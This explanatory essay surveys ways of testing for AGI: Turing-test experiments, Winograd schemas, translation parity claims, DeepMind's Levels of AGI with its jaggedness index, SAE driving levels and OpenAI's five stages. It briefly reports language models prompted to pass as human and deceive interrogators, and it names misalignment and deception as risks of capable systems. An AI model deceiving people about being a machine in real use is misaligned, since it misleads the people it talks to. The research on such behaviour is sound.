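The strongest evidence that AI has passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and its extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The typical game had only eight messages.

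Some models received a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator they were human. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A later round with online workers lasted 15 minutes and used GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

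The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI system to be the human. A score of 50 percent means the interrogators did no better than chance.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
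| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 percent of its games overall, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not simply guessing.

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They followed Turing's text as closely as they could, setting no time limit and comparing the machine with a man imitating a woman. Interrogators spotted GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The men were far better impostors, as interrogators were right in only 16 of the 37 games between a man and a woman.

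Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, since their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to judge the machine. The evidence is weak. In their data, interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games. LLaMa-3.1 did worse with online workers when Jones and Bergen tripled the time, but it still passed, and a drop of that size could be due to chance. The model and the prompt are likelier explanations. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and told it to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, which is very different from the persona of a slangy teenager.

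A Finnish experiment also counts against the time-limit explanation. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They also had the model write its own role prompt, so that its success would depend less on the researchers' skill. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. The sample is small, so the true rate of correct answers, leaving out undecided games, could plausibly be as high as two thirds. The games also involved little questioning despite their length, since the judges asked only about five questions each.

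### What passing the Turing test shows

These experiments give good evidence that the Turing test is too loose. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's overall win rate from 36 to 73 percent without giving the model new knowledge or reasoning ability. A measure of general intelligence should not change that much when a system adopts a persona.

The interrogators mostly did not test general intelligence either. They made small talk in 61 percent of the games Jones and Bergen analysed and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. In Finland, judges often treated colloquial language as a sign of a human, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right.

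The test is also too narrow, because it requires a machine to hide what it does well. Not knowing something an AI would know was one of the most accurate reasons judges gave for choosing someone as the human. A system that was better than people at everything but honest about being a machine would always fail.

Jones and Bergen defend the result by pointing out that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail by admitting what it was. They add that surface tricks alone could not make a machine seem more human than a real person in the same game, as the test requires. Segersven and Henttonen argue that fluent conversation takes more competence than critics admit, because it draws on unspoken knowledge that people normally gain by living in a community. These arguments support the view that the models have considerable social and linguistic skill, but they do not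 show that the skill extends to planning a project or learning a new job. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

A harder version of the Turing test might be a better test of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests lasting hours, expert interrogators, and rewards for correctly identifying the machine. An interrogator who spent an afternoon teaching both players an unfamiliar game and then played it with them would learn much more than one who made small talk. But to pass, the machine would still have to hide any abilities better than a person's.

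### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test that would be harder to trick and easier to mark. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

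In the first sentence, "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second, to the suitcase. People see this at once, apparently because they know how objects fit inside containers. The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must say what "it" refers to.

The pairing was supposed to defeat shortcuts. A program that always chose the most recently mentioned object, for example, would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50 percent on average. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by knowing which words usually appear together. This rule excludes "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," because "racecar" and "fast" often occur in the same text. With these shortcuts removed, common sense seemed to be the only way to solve the pairs.

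AI systems did poorly on the test at first. In the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 percent on a preliminary set of similar pronoun problems. By November 2019, a language model trained on a large collection of such problems had scored 90.1 percent on the main set of schemas, where people score about 95 percent.

Kocijan and colleagues, including two people who had developed the challenge with Levesque, then published a post-mortem. They concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Some of the sentences broke the rules. Other researchers had found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the main set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "roof" often appears with "repaired" and "tree" does not, so a program can choose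 the right answer without knowing anything about storms.

Those 37 sentences are too few to explain a score of 90 percent. The post-mortem also cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who blamed flawed sentences, lenient scoring, and overlap with the models' training data. When they corrected for these problems, the models they tested did much worse.

The more basic mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. People seem to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, so the designers of the pronoun test took success as proof of common sense. Language models could instead learn from enormous amounts of text which reading was more likely. Researchers had made the same mistake with chess, assuming a winning machine would need human judgement.

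The challenge was therefore too loose. It was also too narrow, although it did not demand a rare skill as chess does. Good schemas were so hard to write that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The collection never reached 300 sentences, and it barely covered subjects like farming and needlework, or people's beliefs about what others know.

The post-mortem also says that language models lack reliable common sense. This claim is out of date because models have improved greatly since 2022, but the criticism of the test does not depend on it. Even if today's models have excellent common sense, a high score on Winograd schemas does not show that they do.

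### Human parity in translation

Some milestones failed because the comparison with people was too easy. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, that their system translated as well as people did. Their operational definition of parity was that raters' scores for the machine's translations did not differ significantly from their scores for human ones. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

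Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-tested the claim later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to compare the same machine translations with human ones. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Reading a whole article can reveal mistakes that aren't visible in a single sentence, such as translating the same company's name two different ways.

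Toral and colleagues found another problem in the same year. About half of the test's Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The evidence for parity disappeared when they used only sentences first written in Chinese.

The original test was too loose because it left out much of what makes translation difficult. The definition made it looser still by passing a system whenever testers found no significant difference, which a small or insensitive test is less likely to find. Turing tests that count a result close to 50 percent as a pass have the same problem, which is why Jones and Bergen needed ELIZA to show that their interrogators could spot a machine at all. A better rule would require testers to show that any remaining difference is smaller than a limit set in advance.

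Even a sound result would not have been a milestone for AGI, because translating news is only one skill. Microsoft's researchers did not present their result as anything broader.

### Making coffee and getting a degree

Other proposed tests require a machine to act in the physical world. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary, unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out which buttons to press. Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. The AGI Society lists both alongside Nilsson's employment test, which tests whether a machine can do people's jobs.

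The coffee test is harder to pass by talking. The unfamiliar kitchen is important because a robot that had practiced in only one kitchen could make coffee there and fail in another. But the test covers a single household chore, so a company could pass it by training a robot on thousands of kitchens and coffee machines, even if the robot could do little else. The robot student test is much broader, since a degree takes years and covers many subjects, but it sets a standard that many adults do not meet.

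People disagree most about whether AGI needs a body. Turing thought it didn't, and he liked the imitation game because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual abilities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. A person paralysed from the neck down cannot make coffee but is no less intelligent. Likewise, a robot that drops the mug may have a problem with its hands rather than its intelligence.

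Supporters of a physical test reply that dealing with objects is a large part of human intelligence, and that a system can discuss it convincingly without being able to do it. The Loebner Prize reserved its gold medal for a version of the Turing test based on the stronger claim that nothing can think without a body. The evidence from conversation is mixed. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. But in the Finnish test, questions about the physical world gave the judges no advantage, although only 14 of the 178 rounds relied on them.

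A physical test, such as making coffee, is too narrow for a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks, unless testers separate thought from dexterity. They could do this by having the system direct a person's hands through a camera and a headset. If the system still failed to make coffee, testers could not attribute the failure to a robot's poor dexterity.

### Did critics move the goalposts?

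Many AI researchers complain of an "AI effect", in which people treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it and then decide that it never was one. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If critics do reason this way, no system could satisfy them.

There can be good reasons to drop a test after a machine passes it. If a medical test keeps coming back positive for healthy people, doctors should stop trusting it, and nobody would accuse them of unfairly changing the standard. Critics of an AI test similarly need evidence against it besides the fact that a machine passed.

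One kind of evidence against a test is an objection made before the result, because it can't be an excuse for that result. The Winograd challenge has an unusually good record of such objections. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any progress on understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to score far above chance, eight years after these warnings. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had already argued in 1980 and 1981 that a machine might pass the Turing test by surface mimicry.

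The timing of the criticism looks worse for chess, because Simon and colleagues had promised a great deal and McCarthy's review came out after Kasparov had lost. The better defence of the criticism is that anyone could check how Deep Blue worked and see that it could only play chess. This is a second kind of evidence, about what a system can do when the task changes. Tests that show translators whole articles, or score Winograd problems more strictly, provide the same kind of evidence. A critic who cannot point to any such weakness, and says only that the test must have been too easy because a machine passed it, would not accept any passing result.

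Temtsin and colleagues do some of each in their study. They are consistent in insisting on Turing's original instructions, since three of them were already calling for a faithful version of the test in 2022, before the passes they now dispute. They also suggest that their result may apply to other language models, and that a repeat may not be worthwhile until several more generations have appeared. These suggestions are much harder to defend, because GPT-4-Turbo was nearly three years old when they revised the paper in August 2026, and newer models had already passed other versions of the test.

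Enthusiasts also change the criteria, usually to make them easier to meet. The organisers of the Goostman event treated a forecast as a pass mark, and the translation team counted single sentences as enough. The Turing test can also become harder or easier without any change to its rules, because its results depend on what interrogators expect from machines. People who have spent years talking to chatbots may notice things that an interrogator in 2025 missed.

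The best protection is for both sides to commit early to what passing a test would show. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the designers of the Winograd challenge whether they would be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed their test and did nothing else. An honest "no" would have revealed the test's weakness seven years before a machine passed it. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic and co-author of the post-mortem, has since made such a commitment. With Miles Brundage, he listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

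## How do DeepMind's Levels of AGI work?

Chess, the Turing test and Winograd schemas each tested machines on one kind of task. In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that rates a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

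### Six principles

Morris and colleagues began by comparing nine earlier definitions and tests of AGI, including Turing's game and OpenAI's charter. They drew six principles from the comparison:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This leaves out consciousness and human-like thinking, which AGI may not need.
2. It should cover both generality and performance, because trying every task and doing most of them badly is not enough.
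3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. They matter because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Physical abilities make a system more general, but it can be AGI without them.
4. It should depend on a system's potential, not its deployment, since legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use. A system that could do all of a tax adviser's work would count even if the law required a human to do it.
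5. It should use tasks that people value in real life, even if others are easier to score.
6. It should describe the path to AGI, not only the endpoint, so that people can discuss the risks of each stage.

### Performance and generality

The framework is a grid whose rows are levels of performance, mostly defined by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill. Its columns are "narrow", for systems that do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general", for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples below are from the original grid.

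| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
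| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold | None |

A general system's level is the highest one whose standard it meets on most tasks. Competent AGI is closest to what most people previously meant by AGI. A general system at Level 5 would be artificial superintelligence. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in earlier versions of the paper.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is narrow because it does only this task, and Superhuman because it outperforms the world's top scientists at it.

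Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as general because it could attempt a very wide range of tasks. It wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but it was unreliable at mathematics and facts. They rated it Emerging AGI because it performed at only the Emerging level on most tasks.

A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so on performance alone it would be Superhuman. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't count it as AI. This fits awkwardly with their first principle. They rate the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman, though it also outperforms people at only one kind of task. They must therefore be separating the two by something other than performance relative to people.

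The rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, also shows how much judgement the grid requires. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because it made better images than most people can draw. But Expert requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and drawing better than most people is much easier than drawing better than nine in ten illustrators. They did not rate it higher because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts good enough to get its best results, and some people were selling such prompts online.

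These placings are now history. They describe systems that were current in 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

The grid is also easy to misread. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of the time Emerging AGI overall and Competent narrow AI for only a few tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly reports that they considered these models Competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level. *Defining AI Agents* mistakenly presents the five performance levels as degrees of generality.

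### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a feature of how people use a system and rate it on a separate scale, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Likely to work well with | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | – | Existing risks |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts of it | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
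| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust in the AI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals people did not intend |

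The framework rates capability and autonomy on separate scales mainly because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, people would still need to drive when learning or taking a driving test, and some would still drive for fun. Someone might also have to take over if the sensors failed. Similarly, a company could build AGI and let it act only when asked.

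Risk also depends on both scales, so a single combined score would obscure differences in risk. A model that gives bad financial advice does less harm if a person reads the advice before acting on it than if the model can move the money itself.

A general system can often take on a role at a lower performance level than a narrow system would need, because its abilities are uneven. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, so people can use it as a consultant for those.

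One AI system can be more autonomous than another but less general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate a Waymo self-driving car above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but below it on generality. The car can drive without human control but can't do much else, while the chatbot can help with many subjects but responds only when prompted.

The weakest part of the autonomy scale is its top level. Morris and colleagues say their definition of Level 5 implies a system that can act as people intend without constant oversight and consult them when needed. Yet they also list misalignment as a risk at that level. If the definition requires alignment, a fully autonomous but misaligned system would have no place on the scale.

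*Defining AI Agents* summarises work by Feng and colleagues, who argue that developers can design a system's autonomy independently of its capability. They would therefore measure how much user involvement an agent requires. This involvement would be easier to observe than Morris and colleagues' levels, since testers could count how often the agent stops for approval.

### What the framework leaves open

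Morris and colleagues give percentiles for performance but no equivalent for generality. They acknowledge that applying the general column still requires answering several questions.

The biggest open question is which tasks to include in a test of AGI. "Levels of AGI" suggests a broad mix covering language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning. The mix could include psychological tests designed for people, but only after someone has checked that they suit machines.

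Morris and colleagues also don't settle what share of the tasks a system must pass, or whether some tasks should be compulsory. They call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality", but leave open whether a system that fails at it can still qualify. If learning made up five of 100 tasks and the pass mark were 90, a system that could not learn anything new could still pass by completing the other 95, unless the learning tasks were compulsory.

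*Levels of AGI* also leaves open whether the people an AI is compared with may use tools, including AI. It suggests that the answer may depend on the task. For instance, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it makes more sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. If tool use were widely allowed, the human standard would rise whenever AI tools improved.

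A benchmark for the framework might also need to test dangerous abilities, such as deception or advanced biochemistry. Morris and colleagues lean towards including them, because most also have good uses, and would run the tests in isolated environments. They warn that a public test could give malicious developers a target to train towards.

"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark, because building one is complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. Placing a system in the general column therefore requires judgement. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-authored the framework, wrote in March 2026 that there was still "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI.

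Testing is easier in a single field. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes levels and an evaluation method for engineering alone, where testers can check designs objectively. But passing would show breadth only within engineering.

### Is two grades of generality enough?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the framework a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They propose five grades above zero and place four systems on the scale.

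| Grade | What the system can do | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | – |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | – |

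Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades are more precise about breadth than Morris and colleagues' two columns but less precise about performance. They improve on the columns at the narrow end by separating a program that plays one game from a car that has to steer, plan routes and obey traffic laws. They help less with the systems people most often argue about. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Claude with stronger reasoning and the ability to operate a computer. The grades also use words such as "mastery" and "successfully" without a percentile, and nobody can apply G.4 without a list of the domains of human thought.

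The objection is right, and it follows from Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks at which a system reaches a target level of performance. A range can be wider or narrower, and it shrinks as the target rises. Testers could report it directly. For example, a system might reach the Emerging standard on 96 of 100 tasks, Competent on 81, Expert on 40 and Exceptional on 12. These four numbers contain more information than either a column or a grade, and readers could apply their own pass mark. The numbers would still depend on which 100 tasks the testers chose.

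### Where the percentiles break down

Percentiles work well for tasks that many people do, such as translation or bookkeeping, but badly for rare skills. If only 40 people can do a task, beating 39 of them puts a system at the 97.5th percentile, so it can reach the 99th only by beating all 40. The Exceptional and Superhuman levels are therefore identical for any task that fewer than 100 people can do. When Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, they compared it with top scientists and gave no percentile.

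No percentile exists for tasks that people cannot do. Morris and colleagues expect a superintelligence to have some abilities like this, perhaps including communicating with animals, and they count any such ability as outperforming all humans. That is reasonable for one task, but it could distort an overall rating. A simple barcode reader does something that no unaided person can do at a useful speed, and a long list of such tasks would make a system look superhuman even if none of them were difficult for a machine.

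Majumdar objects to human comparisons in general, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human level" has no fixed meaning. Specifying skilled adults solves part of this problem, but testers still have to decide who is skilled. A professional translator and someone who studied French at school could both qualify.

Skilled adults are also a demanding standard. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that almost everyone would fail many definitions of AGI. Almost everyone would fall short of Competent AGI too if the tasks were mostly professional skills, since few people are as good as the median lawyer, programmer and accountant at once. Most would be rated Emerging. Morris and colleagues could reply that they are rating machines, and that a machine matching skilled people in most fields would matter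 more than one matching an average person. That justifies having a Competent level, but it doesn't explain why general intelligence should begin there.

The Superhuman standard is the hardest to verify. Beating 300 randomly chosen skilled adults would be good evidence that a system had reached the Exceptional level, but no sample can rule out that a better person exists. In chess, testers can use the world champion because players have rankings, but there are no such rankings for comforting a friend or managing a small team. A more practical standard would be to beat the best people that independent testers could find.

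According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, a 2026 DeepMind paper co-written by Legg defines superintelligence differently, as being more capable than large organisations of humans. A system could beat every individual at every task and still fall short of this, because thousands of people working together can do things that none of them could do alone.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that the whole definition is infeasible because performing well at so many tasks would take unlimited resources. This argument is more persuasive for the highest levels than for the lower ones, which require much less. A level could still be testable even if no system could reach it.

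### Weak spots and the jaggedness index

A rule based on "most tasks" can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose the pass mark is 90 of 100 tasks. One system fails ten unrelated tasks, and another fails all ten that involve remembering earlier conversations. Both systems get the same level, but the second would make a poor personal assistant.

In 2026 Morris and colleagues, a largely different team that included Gabriel, addressed this problem in their paper on jaggedness. They describe a system's level as a "floor" of general capability with spikes of much higher ability above it. They recommend publishing a jaggedness profile alongside the level, showing how the system compares with people on each task:

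*z* = (system's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so a *z* of 1 means the system scores one standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues limit *z* to a range such as −3 to 3. Without that limit, one vastly superhuman ability would outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score.

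The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the system's own *z* scores. If there are *n* tasks and the average of the scores is *m*, then:

*J* = √[((*z*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *m*)²) / *n*]

An index of 0 means that the system is equally far above or below people on every task, so a system that does equally badly on every task also scores 0. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models, using a mathematics competition called AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

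| Model | Mathematics *z* | Puzzles *z* | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more on the task where the older model was weaker. If human scores follow a bell curve, the puzzle result rose from about the 15th percentile for the older model to the 68th for the newer one.

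Morris and colleagues present these figures only as an illustration. The figures depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores are relative to entrants in a difficult competition, while the puzzle scores are relative to a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index from 1.50 to 2.01.

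The profile is a good answer to the criticism because it shows where a system is weak. The index is less useful, since two systems with opposite strengths can have the same index. Calling the level a floor also creates a new ambiguity. A floor suggests a minimum across all tasks, but the original rule requires only most of them, and the 2026 paper still allows for "valleys" of lower performance. The paper also doesn't settle which tasks belong in a profile. It offers three options (mental abilities, practical skills, and the tasks people use AI for) and recommends different ones for different readers.

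Morris and colleagues also accept that a level alone could be a poor warning of AI's effects on society. They think a very jagged system might transform some industries long before its floor reached AGI. But they expect a system with only an Emerging floor to have limited effects, however good its strongest abilities are, because most real work also needs some memory and planning.

Jaggedness can also occur within a single task. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of an AI reviewer, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess 72 statistics projects by graduate students. They compared the results with reviews by other students that the course instructor had checked and combined. On average, each AI version found about a third of the problems in the human reviews. The AI versions also raised many problems that the humans had not, including code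 that ran without errors but calculated the wrong quantity. All four versions missed 271 of the problems that people found, and more than half of these concerned the interpretation of results or the logic of the argument.

Lee and colleagues gave three of the versions extra instructions, which changed the kinds of problem they found but left them just as uneven. The comparison is rough, because AI also matched the reviews with one another and nobody checked every extra problem it reported. Even so, a benchmark that counted "reviewing a statistical analysis" as one task would have hidden these weaknesses by giving each reviewer a single score, as would a profile with one bar for that task.

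## What has gone wrong with other ladders?

DeepMind's researchers modelled their framework on the levels of driving automation, which the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. People often mistake the driving levels for stages on the way to a car that can drive itself anywhere. OpenAI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have since drawn up ladders for AI in general, and these have other problems.

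### Who does the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of the standard, sorts driving features by whether the driver or the system does each part of the driving and by where the feature can operate.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Backup if the system can't continue | Where it works |
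|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | Limited conditions |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
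| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is Level 1 because it controls speed but not steering. A Level 2 feature controls both, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. With a Level 3 feature, the person in the driver's seat can look away but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 feature can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if nobody takes over. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, since one car can have Level 2 assistance on motorways and Level 4 valet parking.

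SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the role a manufacturer designed a system for, not how well the system drives. A Level 3 feature is still Level 3 if the person using it falls asleep, and a Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because of one road it can't handle. SAE describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured" and considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level.

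This suits the purpose of the driving levels, since a driver mainly needs to know whether to watch the road. But it makes them a poor precedent for levels of AI performance, because Morris and colleagues intend each performance level to have its own benchmarks. The driving levels are much more like their separate scale of autonomy. Even if the driving levels gave engineers and regulators a useful vocabulary, that is little evidence that performance levels would work as well.

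### Categories mistaken for stages

SAE International helped cause the confusion by describing "a step-wise progression through the levels" in an early summary. In the 2021 version of its standard, the numbers only name categories, and a higher number does not imply better technology or a later arrival. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more capable technology. For simplicity, the standard combines two separate questions, who does the driving and where they can do it, into one series.

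Carmakers have not moved through the levels in order either. In March 2024 BMW introduced a Level 3 option for its 7 Series, priced at 6,000 euros. It let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW decided to drop the option from the version due in April 2026, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Mercedes-Benz had already paused a similar system. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes that decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

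BMW is concentrating on Level 2 instead. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW system that drives hands-off on motorways at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, and recognises traffic lights in cities. It costs a fraction of what the Level 3 system did. Although it is one level lower, it works at more than twice the speed and in more places. Unlike the Level 3 system, it does not allow the driver to look away from the road.

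At Level 3, the carmaker has to build a system that can drive without supervision and still give the person enough warning to take over. The buyer pays for this but cannot go to sleep. Going by electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), Mercedes and BMW seem to have decided that the technology is expensive and useful in only a few situations. This may change if Level 3 systems work at higher speeds. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing one for up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

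Mercedes chose a system known as "Level 2++" for its 2026 S-Class in the United States. The driver must watch the road, as with any other Level 2 system, but a buyer could easily take "2++" to mean "almost Level 3". SAE International rules out fractional and qualified levels because they make it unclear who does what. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE's standard, gives a simpler rule that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

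The marketing names do address a real shortcoming. Level 2 includes systems that only keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance, as well as systems that can also change lanes and handle traffic lights. Buyers want to know which kind they are getting, and they can't tell from the level.

In February 2026, *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026) described Level 4 robotaxis as spreading across major cities while Level 3 stalled among consumers. A robotaxi that serves only selected areas is Level 4 however well it drives. Adding cities does not make it Level 5, which requires driving anywhere in its region of the world, and in any weather, that a typically skilled person could manage.

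### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI's leaders showed employees a list of five stages of AI, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of the document Bloomberg reproduced, and PYMNTS summarises further details from Bloomberg's report.

| Stage | Wording in the document | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | OpenAI believed it was here |
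| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can develop innovations |
| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | – |

According to Fanatical Futurist (2024), OpenAI posted later that month that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon. Quartz reported that executives could change the levels after feedback from employees, investors and the board. Neither the document nor the post included tests or pass marks.

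Without pass marks, each stage could mean several things. A historian and a chemist may both have doctorates but be unable to solve each other's problems. The work of an organisation could mean the work of a corner shop or a car manufacturer. "Agent" has no standard meaning either. *Defining AI Agents* contrasts OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that emphasises a model directing its own processes and use of tools. Requiring an agent to act for "several days" doesn't settle the matter, because an email filter can act for its user for years.

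*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) pointed out that the list also leaves out AGI. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most paid work. A system might do that without being able to coordinate a whole company, so AGI could come before the fifth stage. A system might also make discoveries long before it could do most jobs, so reaching the fourth stage would not be enough to qualify as AGI.

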